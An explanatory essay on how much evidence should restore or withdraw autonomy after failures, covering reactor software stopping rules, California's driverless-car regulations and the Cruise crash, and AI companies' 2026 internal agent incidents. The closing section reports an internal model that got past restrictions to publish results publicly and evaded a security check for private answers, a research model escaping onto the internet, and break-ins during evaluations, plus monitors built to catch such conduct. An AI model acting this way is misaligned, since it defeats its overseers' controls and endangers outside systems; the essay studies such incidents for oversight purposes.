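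E-valuator is a method for deciding whether to stop one run, but an operator would need a record of many runs to decide whether the agent should keep its level of autonomy. Two other methods are more relevant to that decision. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose each new test case based on earlier results without invalidating the error rates, so the auditor can focus on cases where the model seems weak. *CELEUS* (2026) selects informative test questions and gives intervals for a language model's average error that remain valid whenever testing stops. The model must stay fixed throughout, so an operator who updates it has to restart the test.

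## Reactor protection software and the weight of one failure

Restarting a test after every change can be too lenient, though it sounds cautious. When the change is a repair after a failure, starting again from zero erases the failure along with the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them joined discussions about the software that protects a nuclear reactor.

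A reactor's protection system monitors sensors for signs of trouble, such as a broken pipe, and when it detects any, it must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand. The utility wanted to show that its software would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. That modest target was enough because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary system that used no software. The utility offered the test to the regulator as extra evidence, and the reactor's licence did not depend on it.

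The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands in the mix expected in real operation. By the usual calculation, 4,603 demands without a failure show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If the software failed even once, engineers would have to find and remove the fault, since the regulator would not accept a protection system with a known fault. The parties would then have to decide how long the next test should be.

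### The next test after a failure

One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. But if engineers keep retesting, any system eventually passes, even if the repairs don't improve it. Software that fails exactly one demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each test, and would pass after an average of about 99,000 demands.

Littlewood and Wright first consider keeping all the results and assuming that the repair changed nothing. One failure then raises the required total from 4,603 demands to 6,636. (Their tables use a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which requires one demand fewer in each case, so the figures below use 4,602 and 6,635.) If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the software would have to handle another 5,635 without failing, more than the original test required. If it came on the 4,602nd, only 2,033 would remain.

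A late failure therefore earns the software an easier second test, which seems wrong for a reactor. The cause is the form of the requirement. A 99% bound of one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is higher, and places no limit on how much higher. Littlewood and Wright prefer to require a high probability that the software will get through its next m demands without failing. With a uniform prior and N clean demands, that probability is

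(N + 1) / (N + 1 + m).

After 4,602 clean demands, the probability for the next 46 is 4,603/4,649, or about 99%. If one of the N demands failed, the probability becomes

N(N + 1) / ((N + m)(N + m + 1)),

which is roughly the square of the previous fraction. To bring it back to 99%, the total has to double.

| Failures so far | Total demands for a 99% bound of 1 in 1,000 | Total for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 | Total for an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
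|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

Under the prediction rule, even a failure on the last demand leads to a longer second test, of 4,627 demands. The test is longer because software with one failure in 6,635 demands has a 1.4% chance of failing within the next 46, compared with 1.0% for software with none in 4,602, though both meet the 99% bound equally well. A reactor operator needs to know how the software will perform over the coming years, so the prediction rule seems the better of the two.

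### What the failure reveals

All the figures in the table assume that the software is as likely to fail after the repair as before it. Whether that is sensible depends on what we can infer from the failure, which can be interpreted in at least three ways. Suppose the software failed on its 4,000th demand.

If the failure rate has stayed the same, all 3,999 successes still count, and so does the failure. The software then needs another 2,635 clean demands under the 99% bound, or 5,229 under the prediction rule. This assumption is plainly right if nobody has changed the system. Littlewood and Wright keep it even after a repair, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the overall failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused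 an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault would make almost no difference to the failure rate. But a fault that shows up within 4,000 demands is unlikely to be that rare unless the software has a great many such faults, so the assumption is probably too pessimistic after a successful repair.

The failure may instead have come from a fault that engineers have since removed, in which case the old record describes a different system. A strict operator would discard the record and run all 4,602 demands from the start. A more generous one would ignore the failure, keep the 3,999 successes and require only 603 more. Keeping the successes would be reasonable if engineers had found the exact cause, made a small, isolated repair, and replayed the earlier demands without any new errors.

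Repairs vary widely in their effects. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce the results of an experiment in which testers removed faults from a program one at a time. One repair cut the failure rate from about 11% of inputs to 0.26%, and the next cut it only to 0.21%. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems reach a point where a further repair is as likely to do harm as good. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that none of their rules allows for a repair that makes the software worse.

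Finally, the failure may show that the argument for the system's safety was wrong. Every such argument rests on assumptions, for example that the test demands resemble real ones or that two components can't fail together. If the argument implied that a failure was practically impossible and one happened anyway, one of its assumptions was probably false. The earlier successes then lose most of their value as evidence, because a flawed system would usually have produced them too. Besides repairing the fault, the operator has to find out why the argument didn't cover it and what else it may not cover. Even replacing the software may not remove the doubt if the same team builds the replacement, because, as Littlewood and Wright point out, the failure also counts against the team.

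### A flawed design or a sound one

One failure can count strongly against a safety argument. Suppose, for example, that an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that a system's design is flawed, and that a flawed design causes a severe failure, such as a death or a break-in, once in 1,000 trials, compared with once in a million for a sound design.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the design is flawed divided by the probability that it is sound. The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.999/0.999999, so 1,000 clean trials multiply them by 0.368. The odds fall to 0.019, a 1.9% chance of a flaw. A severe failure on the next trial multiplies them by 0.001/0.000001, or 1,000. The odds rise to 19.4, a 95% chance of a flaw.

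The chance of a severe failure on the next trial rises from about one in 50,000 to one in 1,050. If the operator kept running the system unchanged, it would take about 6,900 more clean trials to bring the chance of a flaw back to 1.9%.

The answer depends heavily on the operator's opinion before the first trial:

| Chance of a flaw before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | After one severe failure |
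|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 0.037% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 3.6% |

An operator who began with a 0.01% chance of a flaw could reasonably conclude after the same severe failure that the design was still sound. That starting figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eighteen successes in a row would justify the 5% figure, but a 0.01% chance of a flaw would require nearly 10,000. Few developers of new kinds of autonomous system could point to even 18 comparable projects, so for most of them a single severe failure should make a flaw the more likely explanation.

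One severe failure should barely change the estimated chance of a flaw if sound systems also fail this way fairly often. Suppose a sound design causes a severe failure once in 2,000 trials instead of once in a million, perhaps because a part wears out, while a flawed design still causes one in 1,000. Starting again from 5%, the chance of a flaw falls to 3% after 1,000 clean trials and rises to only 6% if a failure follows. The failure is as harmful as before, but it is only weak evidence of a flaw. If even the sound design's failure rate is intolerable, the operator should withdraw the system whether or not it is flawed.

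A long record has a similar effect. If a system has had ten severe failures in 10 million trials, as its designers predicted, an eleventh raises the estimated rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per million. Someone should still investigate the cause, because the eleventh failure could be of a kind the designers didn't predict.

### A separate count for severe failures

These calculations use the rate of severe failures, which an ordinary pass rate doesn't provide. An agent that failed 2 of 100 tasks would have a better pass rate than one that failed 4, even if one of its 2 failures deleted a customer's database and the other agent's 4 were all harmless.

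Routine successes may provide no evidence about severe failures, because the conditions that cause such failures never arose. A reactor can run for years without needing its protection system, and those years don't show whether the system would work. Similarly, an agent that has processed 10,000 refunds has not shown that it can resist hijacking if nobody has tried to hijack it. To assess the risk of severe failures, the operator should count the occasions when one could have happened, and simulate such occasions if real ones are too rare.

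Even when every trial is relevant, ordinary and severe failures need different limits, as different classes of defect do in a factory. Suppose an operator tolerates ordinary failures in 5% of trials but severe ones in only one trial in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the first limit takes 59 trials without an ordinary failure, while showing that it meets the second takes about 30,000 without a severe one. Yet a single severe failure in 500 trials is enough to conclude, at the same confidence, that the system doesn't meet the second limit. A record of a few hundred trials can therefore justify a demotion for severe failures but can't justify a promotion unless the operator has other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

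Littlewood and Strigini also point out that an alarm's effect on safety depends separately on how often it misses a danger and how often it goes off for no reason. A protection system that shut the reactor down at the slightest doubt would rarely miss a real emergency but would cause many needless shutdowns. If an operator combined both errors in one success rate, a drop in needless shutdowns, the less serious error, could hide a rise in missed emergencies.

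### Conservative Bayesian inference

The flawed-or-sound example used an exact failure rate for each design, which an assessor can rarely justify. Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior is no easier to defend, because it makes very poor software as likely as very good software. When a record contains few failures or none, such assumptions can determine the result.

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer once the test results are taken into account, and the assessor reports that answer.

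Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for a statement of this form has only two possible failure rates. If the assessor wants to claim a rate below one in 1,000 from a clean record, the worst prior puts the favourable 95% at one in a million, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 5% just above one in 1,000, where software that violates the claim has the best chance of passing the test. These are the same numbers as in the flawed-or-sound example, so after 1,000 clean trials any prior consistent with the statement gives at least 98% confidence in the claim.

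A failure changes the worst prior by moving the favourable 95% down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because a failure is least likely at that rate. If that rate is one in a billion, one failure after 1,000 clean trials leaves about 0.005% confidence in the claim, compared with 5% in the original example. The assessor can keep the 5% only by arguing that the rate was never much below one in a million, for instance because hardware breaks down about that often.

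Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use the method to recalculate Littlewood and Wright's prediction rule. They keep only a few features of the uniform prior, mainly a one-in-10,000 chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. To reach a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, the software then needs 46,861 clean demands instead of 4,602. One failure raises the total to 52,320, and two raise it to 75,760. In the clean case, the worst prior puts nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200, which is low enough for the software to pass a long test fairly often but high enough to risk a failure in the next 46 demands.

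Salako and Muhammad show that under some priors, no number of successes can make up for one failure. Suppose the assessor's favourable statement covers failure rates below one in 4,000 instead of one in 10,000. Once a failure has ruled out perfection, the worst prior can put all the remaining probability at one in 4,000. At that rate, the chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is 1.1%, which is above the 1% limit however many successes follow. The operator can't restore the system's autonomy by collecting more trials. They need new evidence about the design that supports a stronger starting belief.

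The method also offers a compromise between keeping an old record and discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car with a clean record in winter that is about to drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that it fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Further winter driving would add little, because it can't show whether summer is as safe.

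The software stays the same in that example, but Zhao and colleagues also apply the approach to a new version of a vehicle. An operator could therefore use it after a repair by stating how confident they are that the repaired system is no worse. That seems better than choosing between 603 and 4,602 further demands, though the result will be only as reliable as the operator's reasons for that confidence.

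None of this helps if the trials are less independent than they look. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a reactor protection system and finds that assuming independence can make the results "extremely optimistic". Software whose true failure rate is too high can still be very likely to pass a long test.

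### How far testing can go

Testing can verify a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands, but some requirements are far stricter. For the most critical equipment in airliners, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That limit is reasonable, because by Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

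Their argument that nobody can demonstrate this by testing starts from a simple result. If an assessor knows nothing about a system beforehand and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A failure-free run of any length gives only an even chance of another of the same length. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

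Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a single failure. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

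Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't make the required reliability practical to reach. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in the program whose repairs they had tabulated and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the airliner requirement. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

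Faster computers provide a partial answer. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely in real life but run quickly in a simulator. If a system receives one input a day and each simulated input takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Reactor protection can benefit because demands on it are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. Showing that with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion demands without a failure. If each demand took a tenth of a second to simulate, 100 computers could run them all in under eight weeks.

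But the assessor then has to trust the simulator and the program that marks each response as right or wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits the conditions that make the software fail, no number of runs can raise confidence above 99%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that faster testing shifts the main source of doubt from the number of trials to the test itself. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their view, what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

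Another reply is that assessors should stop asking for such numbers. In the 1980s and 1990s, the standard for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good development practice instead. Some engineers used the 1993 arguments to defend it. Littlewood and Strigini answered that preferring one set of practices to another implies a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail, so probability is hard to avoid. They seem right, but good practice still matters as evidence. They argue that it gives more support to the belief that simple software may contain no faults than to any particular failure rate.

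Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that the software is perfect, but assumes nothing about how reliable it is otherwise. By the conservative method that Salako and Muhammad describe, after any long run without failure, the chance of another run as long is at least 97%, compared with 50% without that confidence. The chance of a further run ten times as long is at least 93%. A single failure caused by the software removes this advantage completely, because it proves that the software is not perfect. Such confidence is also much harder to justify for a large learned model than for a short program that shuts down a reactor.

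Designers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from any one piece of software. *Design for validation* recommends building systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, didn't allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. Two independent systems that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. However, in experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than independent programs would, partly because the same inputs are difficult for all of them.

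An operator who can't prove extreme reliability in advance can still limit how much depends on the system at each stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which the evidence so far determines how far the next stage of a deployment may go. By the t₀/(t₀ + t) formula, 9,000 trials without a failure give a 90% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. If those also pass without a failure, the next stage can be about 1,100 trials long at the same risk. But the risks of successive stages add up, and the chance of getting from 9,000 trials to 18,000 without a failure is only 50%. An operator who expands this way without stronger evidence about the design should decide how to respond to the first severe failure before it happens.

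## Driverless cars in California: miles to advance, one crash to be suspended

An operator can plan its response to a first severe failure in advance, but a regulator often has to judge the failure after it happens. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. In April 2026, the department adopted new rules that set minimum driving distances for advancing but no numerical threshold for suspension.

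### Three stages

Under the rules summarized in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, and then applies to deploy them commercially. Cars and other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the state previously barred, must cover 500,000, though up to 400,000 of those may be outside California.

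California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to spread these miles across the operational design domain, the roads, hours, weather and other conditions they designed the vehicle for. To test without a driver, they must also report the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures that made the safety driver take over.

The rules put no limit on any of these counts. A car whose driver has to take over every 100 miles can reach 50,000 miles as quickly as one whose driver never does. As with Doctronic's 250 prescriptions in Utah, reaching 50,000 miles proves little, and promotion depends on how the regulator judges what happened during those miles.

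California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires enough testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, a death or an injury, or of making an injury worse. Covington, a law firm, notes that the rules never define "unreasonable risk".

Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they have engineered such risks out of the system. It must cover 14 subjects, including software testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the vehicle's response after a crash. Covington notes that the federal road safety agency only encourages companies to publish safety assessments, and that these tend to be general descriptions. California will examine the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts.

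### What the miles show

If a car drives 50,000 miles without a given type of event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of one event per 17,000 miles or so. The next table applies the same calculation to the other distances in the rules and to two human benchmarks, assuming a constant event rate and no events.

| Clean miles | Where the distance comes from | Highest event rate not ruled out |
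|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Major permit change, light vehicle | 1 in 8,300 miles |
| 50,000 | One testing stage, light vehicle | 1 in 17,000 miles |
| 100,000 | Both testing stages, light vehicle | 1 in 33,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 | Both testing stages, heavy vehicle | 1 in 334,000 miles |
| 3.9 million | Matching the human injury rate | 1 in 1.3 million miles |
| 275 million | Matching the human death rate | 1 in 92 million miles |

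The last figure, the best known, was published by the research institute RAND in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human benchmark behind that figure as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The injury benchmark is the American average for 2013, about 77 injuries per 100 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours, but would need about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million. In RAND's full study, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

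Very dangerous cars could therefore meet the mileage requirement with a clean record. A car that injured people ten times as often as the average human driver would have a 68% chance of covering 50,000 driverless miles without injuring anyone. One that killed people 100 times as often would have a 95% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

Frequent problems are much easier to measure over the first 50,000 miles. If safety drivers take over ten times in that distance, the true rate is probably between one takeover in 2,900 miles and one in 9,200. That is precise enough to distinguish a car that regularly needs its driver to take over from one that rarely does. But we can't tell from these miles how often the car would crash without a driver, because the driver is there to prevent crashes. The number of takeovers also depends partly on how cautious the driver is.

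Even 275 million miles would count only if the car and its driving conditions stayed the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the reactor arguments, on this assumption. Strigini thinks RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. A company that updates its software every few weeks would be combining the records of many different systems.

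The safety case must therefore supply most of the evidence about rare crashes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a design flaw makes a car seriously injure someone every 100,000 miles on average, instead of every 10 million. Driving 50,000 driverless miles without a serious injury lowers that chance only to about 3%. The assessor's confidence comes mainly from the evidence behind the original 5%, such as simulations, track tests of dangerous situations and an analysis of how the car behaves when its sensors are wrong. Because the company writes the safety case, the document's value depends on whether the DMV or its experts can find what the company has overlooked.

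### Which changes require new miles

A company with a permit needs the DMV's approval before it makes any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher, a new area, different days or hours, fewer restrictions on driving conditions, or a new make or model. Each change requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy one.

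Software updates are not among the seven. A company could replace the program that recognizes pedestrians without driving any extra miles for the regulator, but would need 25,000 miles to run the same cars an hour later at night. The company must list each test vehicle's software version when it applies, and the DMV may suspend a deployment permit if the cars have autonomous functions that the application didn't disclose. An update that changes how an existing function works could still avoid both checks.

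Requiring 25,000 miles of testing after every update would probably do more harm than good. That distance is too short to detect a new fault that causes one crash in a million miles, and driving it would delay repairs. The DMV could instead require companies to replay a fixed set of recorded and simulated situations on each new version, and to report any that the old version handled better.

### Who has to prove what

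The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit when it finds that the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk, the same phrase used in the test for approving deployment. The burden of proof differs, however. A company seeking to deploy must satisfy the department that the risk is acceptable, whereas the department needs good cause to find a deployed system's risk unacceptable. If the evidence is inconclusive, the car stays at its current stage, whether that is testing or deployment.

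The department normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days' notice for a deployment permit. It can suspend either immediately, before it has finished investigating, if there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood that a severe injury will occur or worsen before an investigation can finish.

The department can also restrict a company instead of stopping it, by reducing its fleet, area or hours, or by requiring a safety driver in the car again. These measures resemble Utah's removal of single drugs from Doctronic's list. The vehicles can keep driving where the evidence is good, which adds to their record.

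To return from a suspension, a company must explain how it has dealt with the problem. The rules don't require it to drive any new miles, although they require 25,000 for a faster top speed. This difference is defensible for rare faults. If a car fails only when a person is lying underneath it, the company can test the repair by staging that situation on a track with a dummy, but not by driving 25,000 ordinary miles.

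### The Cruise crash

Before October 2023, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, InsideEVs reported.

On 2 October, a human hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). According to the California DMV's suspension order, the car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had wrongly classified the event as a side collision and had not detected her beneath the car.

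Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV's order describes a video that ended at the first stop. According to the order, as quoted by VentureBeat, Cruise did not mention any later movement, and the department learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The department had found that the vehicles were unsafe for the public based on their performance and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also cited an act or omission that made the testing an unreasonable risk, and a practice that required immediate suspension. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the demotion returned it to the first stage.

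Cruise disputed the claim about the video. Its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times on 3 October. The DMV stood by its order, and the Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to the findings the company published, Cruise's staff tried in good faith to show the full video but had technical problems, and they failed to discuss the dragging with regulators. The firm found no proof that they intended to mislead anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to extracts collected by Luu, executives were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the initial collision, so they talked about the other driver and left out what their own car did next. Smith (2024), who writes on the law of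 driverless cars, points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM.

Intent matters for punishment, but much less for the permit. Even by the firm's account, Cruise met with the regulator about the crash and did not tell it about the most alarming part.

### One crash as a number and as a diagnosis

A count of one crash is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. When a fleet has had one event, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is more than 90 times the lower bound, however far the fleet has driven. One such crash in a million miles, for example, would be consistent with a rate anywhere from one in 210,000 miles to one in 19 million. The human driver's part in the crash makes the count even harder to interpret.

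The details of the crash were far more informative. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car and the car can't detect them. The crash therefore exposed a false assumption in the design, which is the most serious of the three ways to read a failure in reactor software. Other cars with the same software would presumably have responded the same way. Their earlier miles provided almost no evidence about this, because they had rarely, if ever, had to decide whether to move with somebody trapped underneath.

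It also revealed a weakness in the DMV's evidence, which depends on companies reporting their own miles, collisions and system failures. If a company reports only half of its serious incidents, a clean report covering 100,000 miles is no better evidence of safety than a clean report covering 50,000 miles from a company that reports them all. After 13 October the department had reason to doubt Cruise's other reports as well, and safe driving could not remove that doubt.

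The order of events suggests that the initial collision did not lead to the suspension. The department knew about the collision on 3 October, but Cruise kept its permits for another three weeks. During that time the department learned that the car had moved again and that Cruise had not mentioned it. Because the department learned both facts together, the case can't show whether either alone would have been enough for a suspension.

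The 2026 rules address both problems. A safety case must now describe how the vehicle responds after a crash and how the company will share information about incidents. The definition of an imminent hazard includes making an injury worse, which is what the Cruise car did. But the data recorder need only keep the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. The DMV can ask for more data, but it would be safer to require the recorder to keep running until someone has inspected the car.

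In addition to the suspension, Cruise faced investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission by January 2024, and accusations of a cover-up could have led to a $1.5 million fine (Fortune, 2024). GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

### Whether to deploy before the evidence is in

If nobody can prove a car's safety before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, some of those miles have to be driven on public roads. According to RAND's 2016 article, cars that go into service early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by an immature system could provoke enough opposition to stop the whole industry.

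Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, later argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to many avoidable deaths. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 33,000 people die. If cars that were 10% safer did all of that driving, about 3,300 fewer people would die each year. A country that waited ten years for cars that were 90% safer would miss that reduction every year it waited.

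Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that such savings are a hope about future cars and don't justify exposing people to cars whose safety nobody has established. The objection is strongest for small improvements. A fleet that causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive about 55 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. Over fewer miles, cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers could produce the same record. The argument for early deployment therefore requires other evidence that the cars are already safer, or strong reasons to expect that they soon will be.

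Larger improvements are easier to confirm, especially for injuries. A fleet that halved the injury rate could show it in about 26 million miles, but one that halved the death rate would need about 1.8 billion. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the national average, human drivers would have injured about 77 people over that distance and killed about one. That is enough distance to tell whether the cars injure far fewer people, but not whether they kill fewer. Because city driving differs from the national average, a fair comparison would also need data on human drivers on the same streets, with injuries defined the same way for both.

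Cars with a long record can still drive dangerously in one particular situation. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The company issued an update and kept its service running. Updating the software without stopping service can be better than a full suspension when a fault has a known trigger, provided someone checks that the update works before children depend on it. California's rules also allow an immediate suspension during an open federal recall, but only of the affected vehicles. That could mean every car when a fleet shares the same software.

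### Letting the fleet grow with its record

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini propose a middle option between waiting and full deployment, called confidence bootstrapping. The car is deployed in stages, and each stage's clean record determines how long the next may be. The assessor judges only whether the car is likely to get through the next stage without a serious crash.

The conservative Bayesian method used for reactor software can give such a judgement a guaranteed minimum. The safety case supports some confidence, θ, that the car will practically never cause a serious crash. For the remaining 1 − θ, the assessor assumes whatever crash rate gives the worst prediction. If x is the chance that a car with such a rate would have completed the miles so far, and the next stage is k times as long, then the chance of completing the next stage without a serious crash is at least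 the minimum over x of

[θ + (1−θ)·x¹⁺ᵏ] / [θ + (1−θ)·x].

| Confidence from the safety case | Next stage as long as the record | Next stage ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 99% | at least 99.7% | at least 99.3% |

If the safety case provides no confidence, the guaranteed minimum is zero however far the car has driven. Otherwise, the minimum depends on the ratio of miles in the next stage to miles already on record, so a fleet with a longer clean record can take on more miles at the same risk.

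California requires companies to test driverless cars in stages, but it doesn't require them to expand their fleets in stages afterward. A company that put 1,000 cars into service, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 100,000 miles on the first day, which equals the total required for light vehicles across both testing stages. A company may state its expected fleet size in the safety case, but the rules provide for fleet limits only as an enforcement measure. Tying the number of cars to the miles already driven without incident would expose fewer people to a fault that the tests had missed.

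Each software update or new city would require reassessing how much the earlier miles count. If the car caused a serious crash, the company would need new evidence about the design before expanding again, as with reactor software.

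## AI companies' own agents in 2026: withdrawal and return after incidents

AI companies that run their own agents internally mostly decide for themselves when to restrict an agent and when to restore its freedom, whereas California's regulator judges cars that other organizations build. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026. They usually restricted an agent after one or a few incidents and restored its freedom after adding safeguards. Neither company published a rule requiring a set number of successful trials before an agent's freedom was restored.

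| Decision | Trigger | What the company withdrew | What it required for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Unauthorized actions during internal use | Internal access | New tests, training and monitoring; replays of past failures |
| OpenAI, July–August | A break-in at Hugging Face and other services | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; some training | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of good behaviour for the largest training run |
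| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape onto the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Break-out tests, repairs and a ban on internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | The release planned for October | Meeting its safety criteria |
| Anthropic, July–August | Break-ins during outside evaluations | Cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |

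### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI gave it limited, monitored use inside the company. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat service, but it got past its restrictions and published them on a public website. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured the new behaviour. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

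OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

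OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or how many sessions there have been since the return. A replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so suppose the model attempted something serious in 10 of 20 replays. A monitor that caught all ten attempts could still miss up to 26% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. It could do worse on new kinds of misconduct, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with the old ones in mind.

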